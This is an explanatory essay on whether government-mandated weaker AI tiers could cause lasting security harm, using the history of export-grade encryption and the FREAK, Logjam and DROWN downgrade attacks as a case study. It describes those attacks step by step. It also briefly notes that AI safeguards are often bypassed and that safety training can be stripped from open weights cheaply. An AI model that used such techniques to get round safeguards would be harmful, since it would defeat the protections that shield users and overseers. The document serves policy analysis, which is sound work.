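# Could mandated weaker AI models for foreign or unvetted users cause lasting security harm?

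## Weaker tiers in encryption and in AI

A weaker tier is a less capable or more restricted version of a product, given to foreign or unvetted users. The question is whether governments that require weaker tiers of AI models could cause security harm that outlasts the requirement. Something similar happened with encryption. In the 1990s the United States generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only in a weak form, and in 2015, some fifteen years after Washington had relaxed the rules, researchers showed that attackers could still exploit the weak option. The question became a practical one for AI in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a letter ordering that foreign persons could not use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two new AI models from the American company Anthropic, without a licence. The order lasted only 18 days, but according to Chicago Policy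 Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), it points toward a regime in which different countries receive different versions of the same American AI systems. The phrase "export-grade" comes from the encryption rules, but the article doesn't discuss encryption, and whether the comparison holds is less obvious than the phrase suggests.

### Secret keys and public keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simpler kind both sides hold the same secret key, a string of bits, each of them a 0 or a 1. A well-designed cipher leaves an attacker no better method than trying one key after another, so the number of possible keys puts a ceiling on its strength. US rules generally allowed 40 bits in exported mass-market software, which gives

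2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

possible keys, about 1.1 trillion. That sounds like a lot. On average the attacker finds the right key halfway through, after some 550 billion attempts, and Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, worked out what those attempts cost at the time. A programmable chip that tested 30 million keys a second, at about $400 mounted on a card, would need five hours. Spread over three years of continuous use, that came to eight cents per key. Two French students had already recovered a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser's encryption for nothing, in a few days, with idle time on their school's computers.

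Each bit added to a key doubles the time needed to search for it. For $10,000, an attacker could buy 25 of those chips and find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes on average. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so the same search would take 2^16, or 65,536, times as long, which is about a year and a half. At 128 bits, an ordinary length today, the search would take 2^88 times as long as at 40 bits. That is roughly 3 followed by 26 zeros, and no budget could make the search feasible.

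Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so companies had no engineering reason to prefer the shorter key. They also pointed out that a key of fixed length gives less protection every year. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, twenty years of progress cancel out about 14 bits of key length. Cryptosystems also tend to outlive the products that carry them. The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), with its 56-bit key, had by then been in use for more than twenty years.

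A browser and an online shop that have never dealt with each other have no shared secret key to encrypt with. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains.

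A 512-bit public key is far weaker than a 512-bit secret key. Finding the secret key means searching 2^512 possibilities, which is hopeless, but breaking the public key only requires factoring one 512-bit number, and mathematicians know shortcuts for factoring. Blaze and colleagues estimated that public keys need to be ten or more times as long as secret keys for the same protection. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post from September 2026, gives more exact figures. An 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit secret key, and a 2,048-bit RSA key, the current recommended minimum, is about as strong as a 107-bit one. The post was written because an engineer had just factored an 862-bit number. Later that month, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring an 896-bit number with the help of the AI model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, that run took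 ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics chip would do in 30 years. The usual export limit for public keys was 512 bits, hundreds of bits shorter than either number.

Export-grade encryption means encryption weak enough to meet the US export rules of the 1990s, typically with 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys.

### How a browser and a server agree

TLS, earlier called SSL, is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Two programs written years apart may support different ciphers, so TLS has them negotiate which one to use. In older versions of the protocol, the negotiation went roughly as follows.

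1. The browser sends the server a list of the combinations of encryption methods it can use.
2. The server picks one combination and replies with its choice and its public key.
3. The two sides use public-key encryption to settle on a fresh secret. In a common early arrangement the browser made up a random value and sent it scrambled with the server's public key.
4. Both sides derive the same secret keys from that value, exchange a check on the messages so far, and switch to encrypted traffic.

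The first two steps take place before the two sides share any key, so those messages are unencrypted, and someone between the browser and the server can try to alter them. The check in the fourth step is meant to detect such tampering, but it relies on keys from the same negotiation. If the attacker has steered the negotiation toward keys weak enough to break in time, the check may offer very little protection. This is a downgrade attack, in which someone between two parties makes them use a weaker option than both would have chosen. Researchers published two such attacks against export-grade encryption in 2015, called FREAK and Logjam. *Encryption and the Consequences of Public Policy*, a note on the two attacks by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes how a Logjam attacker inserts data during the negotiation to force the weak option.

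### Models, weights and safeguards

Current AI models are programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that largely determine how it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. A provider can create a weaker tier by changing either the model or the system.

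A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, given the hardware, run and alter them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release a host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues write that a host can roll out a fix to everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and cannot recall the weights. Chicago Policy Review contrasts a hosted model with a fighter aircraft, which stays largely as it was when delivered. An open-weight model is much closer to the aircraft, as was a browser installed from a disk in 1996.

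Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to keep people from misusing or manipulating a model. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, while a classifier is a separate automated system that flags requests or answers in a restricted subject, such as breaking into computers. All of these fail to some degree. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, even though developers have made progress. Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), anyone can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters on these models, which lag the best proprietary ones by only several months. Toh and Jain cite experiments that removed safety training from open weights for a few hundred dollars.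 A weaker tier that consists of filters is therefore only an option for a hosted model. If the weights are public, the model itself has to be less capable.

### Three kinds of restriction

"A weaker version for foreigners" can mean several things, and a good deal of the argument about AI access runs them together.

A weaker tier can mean a less capable model, which cannot do a given task no matter who asks. Toh and Jain propose this for the general public. Their broadest tier, for learning, is open to anonymous users and often comes with public weights. Its limits are built into the model's design rather than added later through policy. A commercial example is Claude Opus 4.8, which Fortune (2026) described as less powerful than the two models that the June 2026 order covered.

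A weaker tier can also be a capable model whose abilities the provider blocks with stricter filters. Fable 5 seems to be the clearest case, because Anthropic had pitched it as a safer version of Mythos, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity so strong that many users complained they were too broad, along with a rule that the company keep customer data for 30 days to study attempts to get around them. The same statement concedes that someone will probably find a general way past the safeguards eventually. A user who gets past the filters has the strong model again, whereas a user who gets past the refusals of a model that lacks the ability still has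 only a weak model.

A provider can also withhold the model altogether. The June 2026 order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 that Friday could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, so in practice losing the strong model was much like being assigned a weaker one. The security effects may differ, because withholding a model does not require anyone to build, ship or maintain a second version that could remain in use later.

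Export-grade encryption most resembles a less capable model, rather than a filtered one, because the key itself was weak. Unlike a 40-bit key, which gave its owner less protection, a less capable model gives its user less ability, and whether that makes anyone less safe depends on what the user wanted the ability for. A weaker model would hinder a hospital searching its own software for flaws, but it would also hinder a gang searching the same software.

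### What counts as lasting harm

Lasting harm is damage to security that continues after the rule requiring the weaker tier has ended. The French students' result showed that foreign users of a Netscape browser had poor protection while the rule was in force. By itself, this is not lasting harm, because it could in principle have stopped on the day they upgraded. Lost sales and diplomatic resentment count only if they leave somebody with less secure systems.

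Some of the lasting harms fall on the restricted users, and others fall on everyone else. Anyone who recorded a foreign company's 40-bit traffic in 1996 can easily read it today, and some encrypted data, such as medical records, needs to stay confidential for a lifetime. FREAK and Logjam, by contrast, affected people whose own software supported strong encryption and who may never have heard of the export rules. A government might knowingly accept harm to the restricted users, or even want it, but it is hard to see why any government would want harm to everyone else.

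Old technology can persist without help from governments, as DES did, so a rule deserves blame only for the damage it added. The link between export regulations and FREAK looks fairly direct. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, a set of slides from the 2016 Black Hat security conference, says that FREAK would not have existed without the regulations. Nobody can yet make such a comparison over fifteen years for AI models, so the most anyone can do is use four questions to look for the conditions that made the harm last in encryption.

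1. Does the weaker version remain in systems that others rely on? An option that a server still accepts can survive long after the last customer who needed it. With AI, the places to look are downloaded weights and the products that other companies build on a weaker model.
2. Can someone move unrestricted users onto it? The Black Hat slides locate the cause of FREAK in the interaction between export and non-export options, each of which programmers had implemented correctly. Neither would have looked faulty in isolation.
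3. Is its weakness hidden? By January 1996 anyone who cared to read about 40-bit keys could learn that they offered virtually no protection, and could plan around it. Users who do not know that they have the weaker version cannot.
4. Can one party remove it everywhere? No company or government controlled all the browsers and servers that spoke export-grade TLS. The provider of a hosted model controls every copy, at least as long as nobody steals the weights, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on the day of release.

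## How export rules put weak encryption into shared software

In the 1990s, US law did not limit the encryption Americans could use within the country. But many used software with 40-bit encryption because the companies that made their browsers and operating systems also wanted to sell abroad.

### From munition to ordinary export

Encryption had long been used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies, and US law still classed it with weapons when ordinary software began to need it. It was on the US Munitions List, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. The fullest account of the rules from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of 16 people, 13 of whom had clearance to see classified material. The report dates the 40-bit limit to a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers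 Association, a trade body. The State Department would transfer control of a mass-market program to the Commerce Department, which generally required no prior approval for exports, if the program met certain conditions. The program had to keep to the 40-bit and 512-bit limits and prevent users and other programs from altering the encryption.

The State Department printed these conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their regulations, and could change them without asking for public comment. The committee looked for an analysis behind the number 40, found none, and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise.

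President Clinton's memorandum *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 15 November 1996) ordered the transfer of export control over non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Export Administration set out the terms on 30 December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). For two years, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they committed to key recovery products, which let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. They had to renew the permission every six months and show progress against an agreed plan. A 40-bit mass-market program needed only a one-time review, which could take as little as seven days.

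Business and privacy groups objected to key recovery, and the government gradually retreated from it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let companies export 56-bit products without a key recovery plan from 31 December 1998. Insurers, health organisations and online merchants in listed countries could receive products with keys of any length. On 14 January 2000, the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) generally relaxed the rules. It allowed exports of any key length, usually after a technical review, to individuals and companies everywhere except seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.

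### What the government hoped to gain

The National Research Council's committee concluded, partly from talks with senior officials, that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and, by making every exporter ask permission, to give the government a detailed view of commercial products and some influence over them. Intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to intercept less in the long run, and wanted to delay this. In his memorandum, Clinton publicly justified the controls on the grounds that encryption used abroad could damage national security and foreign policy, and that criminal organisations could use it to threaten people in the United States and elsewhere. He also acknowledged that people had legitimate reasons to want encryption and that the market for it mattered to the American economy.

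The export controls do seem to have slowed the use of encryption worldwide. The National Research Council judged that they had, largely because American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products. This did not apply to major powers, which had their own ciphers. The committee also noted that few Americans used encryption either, so lack of interest probably explained part of the delay.

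People could easily download separate encryption programs, but the committee thought these threatened intelligence gathering less than encryption built into popular products, because fewer people would bother to use them. In effect, the policy relied on most people using whatever encryption came with their software. This made the policy workable for a while, but it also put weak encryption where people were least likely to re-examine it.

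The National Research Council treated information security and intelligence gathering as equally legitimate aims, and still concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Its committee recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and raising the threshold periodically as technology improved, Tech Monitor reported. A fixed key length gives less protection each year, and a rising threshold would at least have slowed that loss.

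### One product for two markets

A company could sell strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad by making two editions of its product, as Netscape did with its browser. The boxed edition, sold in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys. Netscape limited the edition it distributed over the internet to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was so much more convenient than buying the box that the weak edition became by far the more common one even in the United States, according to the National Research Council. VeriSign, which sold the certificates websites use to prove their identity, also noted that export browsers were in common use within the country.

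Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with the same default 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many never would.

Writing the code for a second key length cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions of a product for years cost much more. About half of the industry's sales were to foreign customers. The committee thought uncertainty made the export controls more likely to affect domestic products than the differing power and safety standards that makers of electrical goods routinely handle. A company could not know in advance whether an encryption product would get its licence, and the State Department could refuse for classified reasons that it would not disclose to the company. Major vendors therefore tended toward a single version weak enough to pass the review, which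 the committee called a "lowest common denominator". Even the FBI told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products in the United States.

### Servers that accepted both strengths

The two editions still had to work together, so a website that wanted foreign customers had to accept 40-bit connections. Netscape's *Introduction to SSL*, a guide mainly for server administrators, explained that if they disabled all the 40-bit ciphers, generally only browsers available in the United States could connect. Administrators who wanted to reach the most users might therefore enable as many ciphers as possible, including weak ones. The browser and server would use the strongest cipher they both supported, so two American programs would still get strong encryption.

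This was reasonable advice as long as nobody interfered with the negotiation. The guide also advised anyone worried about eavesdroppers to turn off the 40-bit ciphers if their users could legally have something better. But a shop with customers in several countries usually ended up with a server that offered strong encryption and kept 40-bit encryption as a fallback. The FREAK and Logjam attacks later exploited leftover options like these.

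Banks got better treatment, and national security officials agreed early on that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. But a foreign bank with strong encryption on its server still had customers whose export browsers were limited to weak encryption. Server-Gated Cryptography got around this. In June 1997, Microsoft (1997) announced a Commerce Department licence to put 128-bit encryption into both the domestic and the export versions of its internet products, beginning with Internet Explorer 4. The browser opened a connection as usual and switched to 128 bits if the bank's server replied with a special kind of certificate. Otherwise, the session generally went ahead at 40 bits. In the version that Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal patented for Netscape, the two sides switched by running a second negotiation with the strong ciphers. More than 20 banks were due to use Microsoft's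 system when the company released it that September (Microsoft, 1997).

Foreign customers now had browsers that contained strong encryption. It was off by default, and only a website with a certificate from one of a few approved issuers could turn it on, according to the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography*. This weaker tier was closer to a filtered AI model than to a less capable one, because the strong capability was present but blocked. The browser still included the 40-bit ciphers because it needed them for every site without the special certificate.

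### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

Lotus Notes, a program that companies used for email and shared documents, also came in two editions, one for North America and one for everyone else. Its developers wanted to give foreign customers encryption keys longer than 40 bits, and in January 1996 they announced a deal with the US government that allowed this. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996) described how the new International Edition worked.

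1. Whenever Notes needed a key to encrypt data, it picked a random 64-bit number.
2. If the International Edition was involved and the data was confidential, Notes encrypted 24 of those 64 bits with a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the data.
3. The receiving copy of Notes recalculated the attachment, and refused to decrypt the data if the attachment was missing or wrong. To get rid of it, someone would have had to modify the software at both ends.
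4. A US agency that intercepted the data could recover the 24 bits with its private key. It then had only the other 40 to search for.

Anyone else had to search all 64 bits. The extra 24 bits multiplied the work by 2^24, or about 16.8 million, so the $400 chip that could find a 40-bit key in five hours would have needed more than 9,000 years. For a foreign company worried about criminals or competitors, this was much stronger protection than the ordinary export limit allowed.

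The scheme was also fragile because every foreign customer's extra protection depended on the US government keeping a private key secret. Anyone who stole that key would have needed only a 40-bit search, just as the government did. The scheme also depended on how Notes handled padding. Notes mixed random data into the 24 bits before encrypting them, and it had to encrypt this padding when sending it to the recipient. An attacker who learned the padding could try all 2^24 possibilities for those bits and then search the 2^40 possibilities for the rest of the key, which is hardly more work than breaking a 40-bit key.

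Only data that stayed entirely within the North American Edition lacked the attachment, so an American who wrote to a colleague on the International Edition apparently also sent a message that the US government could read with a 40-bit search. Kaufman granted that the export controls had worked by one measure, because no encryption had come into mass use worldwide and most communications were still unencrypted. But the company opposed the controls. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, said "we were desperate enough" to negotiate a short-term solution, according to the Wall Street Journal summary in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

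### Why the weak options stayed

By January 2000 export browsers were in use all over the world, and the new rule did not change them. A website that immediately dropped 40-bit encryption would have turned away visitors whose browsers could do nothing better. The University of Cambridge suggested doing so where strong encryption was necessary and recommending an upgrade, since browsers that old must have other security bugs anyway. Others kept supporting the old browsers. According to Microsoft's *Server-Gated Cryptography*, the company still built the feature, a workaround for the export limit, into the web server for Windows Server 2003, and in 2009, nine years after the limit ended, VeriSign was still offering the special certificates for visitors with export versions of Internet Explorer older than 5.5.

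Compatibility with old copies made it harder to strengthen encryption even in products that the export limit had never covered. In describing the Lotus scheme, Kaufman said the company meant to lengthen the keys in its domestic edition but faced "real world issues around backwards compatibility" with the copies its customers already had.

A leftover 40-bit option was also easy to forget. Two up-to-date programs would agree on strong encryption, so the weak cipher went unused and caused no error messages. An administrator who had enabled every cipher in the 1990s, for good reasons, would have had to remember years later to disable the weak ones. If Americans were unlikely to replace the weak module in their own copy of Windows, they were probably no more likely to audit the ciphers on a server that seemed to work.

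The government did not tell exporters to strengthen or withdraw their weaker products. The preamble to the 2000 rule mentions no such duty, only what exporters were now allowed to do. For example, they could lengthen the keys in any product the Bureau of Export Administration had already classified, if a company official certified in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Weak products also kept a small advantage in paperwork, because the same rule lifted most controls from 64-bit mass-market software and from certain products with 512-bit key exchange, while some stronger products still had reporting requirements.

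The old conditions had probably also made the weak encryption harder to remove. Exported software could not let anyone alter its encryption, so companies had a reason not to put the encryption in a separate, replaceable part. One major vendor told the National Research Council that it hesitated to divide up even its internal code this way, for fear of failing the export review. A company that instead spread the encryption through the rest of the program could not later take out the 40-bit ciphers without reworking the product around them.

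## How the weak option was used against users of strong encryption

By 2015 the main browsers no longer offered export-grade encryption, but many servers still accepted it. FREAK, Logjam and a third attack from 2016, DROWN, exploited those servers to break connections with browsers that refused weak encryption, even though one side's refusal should have kept the connection strong. FREAK relied on 512-bit export-grade RSA keys, Logjam on 512-bit keys for another public-key method, Diffie-Hellman, and DROWN on 40-bit secret keys.

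### FREAK

The team that found FREAK was studying a more general problem. TLS offers many encryption methods, each with its own sequence of messages, and the standard leaves programmers to combine the sequences in one program. In *A Messy State of the Union*, the journal version of a 2015 paper, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) tested popular TLS programs by sending them sequences in which a message was missing, repeated or out of place. A correct program would have reported an error and closed the connection, but many carried on.

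One of the out-of-place messages existed because of the export rules. In an ordinary RSA connection, the browser generates a random value and encrypts it with the public key in the server's certificate. That key was usually too long for export, so for an export-grade connection the server sent an extra message containing a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key. This message should never appear in an ordinary RSA connection, but several widely used programs accepted it there and replaced the long key from the certificate with the short one.

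An attacker between the browser and the server could use this mistake as follows.

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption. The attacker changes this to a request for export-grade RSA and passes it to the server.
2. The server still supports export-grade RSA, so it replies with its certificate and a signed 512-bit key. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary RSA and passes it to the browser.
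3. The browser checks the signature, which is genuine, and encrypts its random value with the 512-bit key.
4. The attacker factors the 512-bit key, recovers the random value and derives the secret keys for the connection.

With those keys the attacker could also forge the negotiation's final check, which should have detected the tampering. The attacker could then read and change everything the two sent each other, including passwords, while the browser showed a secure connection.

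Factoring the key took hours, much longer than a browser will wait. But generating a new 512-bit key for every visitor was slow, so OpenSSL, a TLS library that many servers use, let a server reuse one key until it restarted, typically for days. An attacker could fetch the key, factor it and then use it against visitors until the server changed it.

More than 25 percent of HTTPS servers (web servers that use TLS) still supported export-grade RSA, according to internet-wide scans cited by Beurdouche and colleagues. Their list of faulty browsers includes the desktop versions of Chrome, Safari, Internet Explorer and Opera, as well as most mobile browsers, but not Firefox. To show that the attack was practical, the researchers downloaded 512-bit keys from many prominent websites, factored them on rented computers and built a demonstration.

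### Logjam

Browser makers could stop FREAK by correcting their programs, because the faulty ones had broken the TLS standard, but a browser that followed the standard could still be open to Logjam. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), an update of a 2015 paper, describes this attack on Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret even while others listen in.

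Both sides use the same public prime number p and base g. One side picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, which is the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other side picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, and both arrive at g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23 and g = 5, for example, the secret numbers 3 and 7 produce the messages 10 and 17, and both sides end up with 14. An eavesdropper who sees 10 and 17 has to work back to the 3 or the 7, which is called computing a discrete logarithm. This is easy for a prime like 23 and infeasible for a long enough one. The export rules limited the prime to 512 bits.

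In TLS, the server chooses the prime and signs it together with its half of the exchange. The signed message has the same structure in ordinary and export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and the signature doesn't cover which of the two the server selected. An attacker could therefore ask the server for the export-grade version and pass the signed reply to a browser that had asked for the ordinary one. The reply contained a valid prime with a genuine signature, and most browsers accepted the prime even though it was short.

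At this point the browser and the server had different records of the negotiation, and the final check would have revealed the mismatch. To forge the check, the attacker had to compute a discrete logarithm before the browser gave up. The best method, the number field sieve, has four stages. The first three take most of the work and depend only on the prime, so anyone who has completed them for a particular prime can break each connection that uses it fairly quickly. Mathematical cryptographers knew this well, but according to Adrian and colleagues, most of the people who built and ran the systems did not.

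Generating suitable primes takes some computation, so most server software came with a ready-made one. Among popular websites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 82 percent used a single prime built into the Apache web server. Another 10 percent shared a second prime, and the remaining 8 percent used 463 different ones.

Adrian and colleagues completed the first three stages for each of the two common primes in about a week. For one prime, the first two stages took 18 hours using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores, and the third took five days on a smaller cluster. Breaking a connection then took a median of 70 seconds on one server. This was too slow for some browsers, but the researchers found ways to keep certain connections open for longer, and some servers reused their half of the exchange for hours. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the week-long computation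 to about two days.

Reuse of the prime greatly reduced the work needed to attack many websites. A FREAK attacker had to factor each website's key separately, which took about four days per key on the server that Adrian and colleagues used for their 70-second computations. A Logjam attacker could attack more than nine in ten of the vulnerable websites after two weeks of preparation.

In March 2015, 8.4 percent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable to Logjam, as were 3.4 percent of all HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust. These figures measure how many servers an attacker could have used, not how many people lost data. The attack took some expertise to carry out, and attackers had probably not used it widely before the researchers published it.

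### DROWN

FREAK and Logjam both got a browser to use a weak key. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) decrypted connections without interfering with them, even though they used a current version of TLS with a 2,048-bit RSA key. The attack exploited an older protocol on a server that held the same private key.

The older protocol was SSLv2, an early version of TLS. According to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*, SSLv3 replaced it in 1996, but SSLv2 was not formally retired until 2011. Security professionals knew that SSLv2 was unsafe, but they saw little harm in a server that still accepted it because modern browsers would not use it.

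The attack builds on one that the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. An eavesdropper who records a browser's encrypted random value cannot read it, but can send altered copies of it to the server. If the server reacts differently to copies that decrypt to something well-formed, each reaction reveals a little about the original. As a standard defence, servers substitute a random value when a copy decrypts to nonsense and then continue, so that both cases look the same from outside.

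This defence failed in SSLv2 because the server sends an encrypted message before the other side has proved that it knows the key, and because only 40 bits of the key are secret when the connection uses an export-grade cipher. An attacker can therefore try every key until they find the one the server used. To test an altered copy, the attacker sends it twice and compares the resulting secrets. They match only if the copy was well-formed, because the server substitutes a new random secret each time it receives a malformed one.

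To decrypt one connection, an attacker needed to record about 1,000 of them, connect to the SSLv2 server about 40,000 times and perform roughly 2^50 trial encryptions, which is about as much work as trying every 40-bit key 1,000 times. Aviram and colleagues tuned their software to test 515 million keys a second on a single graphics card that cost about $400. At that speed, one card can try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes. The whole attack took under eight hours on rented Amazon computers and cost $440. The attacker could not choose which of the 1,000 connections to decrypt, but a single one might contain a password or the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

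About 17 percent of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2, but 33 percent, or more than 11 million, were vulnerable because many others used the same RSA key as a server that did. For example, a company might have turned SSLv2 off on its website but left it on for its email. In their conference slides, Aviram and colleagues list two reasons for sharing keys: certificates cost money, and a certificate doesn't specify which protocol versions it is for.

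The email administrators had a sensible reason to leave SSLv2 on. Mail servers that cannot agree on encryption often send the message unencrypted, so even bad encryption seemed better than none. Of the servers that accepted encrypted mail on the standard delivery port, 28 percent supported SSLv2. But leaving it on for email endangered websites that had dropped the protocol. A weaker version can therefore do harm even if no one moves unrestricted users onto it, if the two versions share something as important as a private key.

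Aviram and colleagues also found a much faster version of the attack, which relied on bugs in OpenSSL and affected 26 percent of HTTPS servers. It took less than a minute on one ordinary processor, fast enough to interfere with a connection while the browser was still setting it up. The bugs had been in OpenSSL since at least 1998. A programmer removed them in March 2015 while fixing something else, without realising that they made this attack possible.

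### The falling price of a 512-bit key

The export limit stayed at 512 bits while keys of that length became much easier to break. In the mid-1990s, researchers who had just factored a smaller number estimated that any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars could break a 512-bit RSA key. Cavallar and colleagues publicly factored one on 22 August 1999, less than five months before the US government relaxed the rules. The calculation took about 8,400 MIPS-years (one MIPS-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second). The team noted that keys of this length often protected electronic commerce, "at least outside the USA".

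| Year | Equipment | Time to factor one 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Computers of a large academic collaboration | 7 months |
| 2009 | One computer | 2.5 months |
| 2012 | One rented Amazon machine | 72 hours |
| Early 2015 | A rented Amazon cluster | 7 hours |
| Late 2015 | A rented Amazon cluster with better-tuned software | Under 4 hours, for $75 |

The $75 result did not require any expertise in factoring. Many people who worked with encryption still overestimated how hard 512-bit keys were to break, and hundreds or thousands of these keys were still in use for websites, email and other services. Even Beurdouche and colleagues wrote cautiously in their original 2015 paper that factoring one would take weeks at most, which they changed to hours in their later version.

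The decline came only partly from faster computers. Programmers also kept improving the software for the number field sieve, which works for factoring too, and cloud services let people rent hundreds of processors for an afternoon instead of buying them. Adrian and colleagues estimated that breaking a 512-bit key takes about a third of a core-year, or four months on one processor core. Most of the work can be split across many machines, and enough of them can finish in hours. For a 1,024-bit key, their crude estimate was over a million core-years.

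Public factoring records have since moved well past 512 bits. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, in a database of prime numbers). Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 16 days later on idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. That was still the public record on 1 December 2026, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* attributed the year's results to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. The site estimates that a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

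Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit key, once a normal length for strong encryption. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to use fewer resources to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them.

### What the rule caused and what the bugs caused

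Adrian and colleagues took Logjam as a warning against deliberately weakening encryption. They write that 512-bit keys were originally meant to be breakable only by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, but that twenty years of better algorithms and hardware made it possible for many others to break them. Aviram and colleagues drew much the same lesson, and described the export-grade methods as broken "even to enthusiastic amateurs". However, the researchers' own measurements don't support blaming the weak tier alone.

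Most of the damage depended on the export rule. Without it, servers would have had no export-grade RSA keys for a FREAK attacker to factor, and no export-grade Diffie-Hellman for a Logjam attacker to request. The general form of DROWN would have been infeasible, because each search would have been for a key much longer than 40 bits.

But export-grade ciphers on a server did little damage as long as the negotiation worked properly. Adrian and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could break every 512-bit Diffie-Hellman prime, but could not tamper with the negotiation, could reach 118 popular websites. These sites used a 512-bit prime even with a modern browser, as the FBI's website for tips from the public did in April 2015. An attacker who could also exploit the gap in TLS could reach 45,100 sites, about 380 times as many. Likewise, a browser that rejected the unexpected message was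 safe from FREAK even if the server supported every export-grade RSA cipher in the standard.

The rule provided the weak keys, but using them against users of strong encryption depended on other people's mistakes. FREAK worked because individual programmers had failed to follow the standard. Logjam exploited a flaw in the standard itself, whose designers had not made the server sign its choice of method. DROWN relied on both a badly designed old protocol and the habit of sharing keys.

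This division is not clear-cut, because programmers made some of their mistakes in features that existed only because of the rule. The extra message in FREAK was part of RSA connections only because export-grade keys had to be short. The fast variant of DROWN is an even better example, because it exploited a field that SSLv2 needed only for export-grade keys. To keep the secret part of these keys down to 40 bits, SSLv2 sent the rest unencrypted in this field. Strong ciphers had no use for it, but OpenSSL accepted data in the field for strong ciphers too, and replaced part of the secret key with whatever the attacker had sent. An attacker could leave only one byte of the key unknown at first, then add the other unknown bytes one at a time. This way, they could recover the 128-bit key of an SSLv2 connection with 15 connections and about 1,920 guesses. Aviram and colleagues then used the same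 error to decrypt modern TLS connections.

That error affected strong ciphers. An SSLv2 server could have remained vulnerable even after an administrator removed every 40-bit cipher, because it still contained the code that supported them. It seems fair to count this as harm from the export rule even though nobody used a weak key, but the link is less direct than in FREAK or Logjam.

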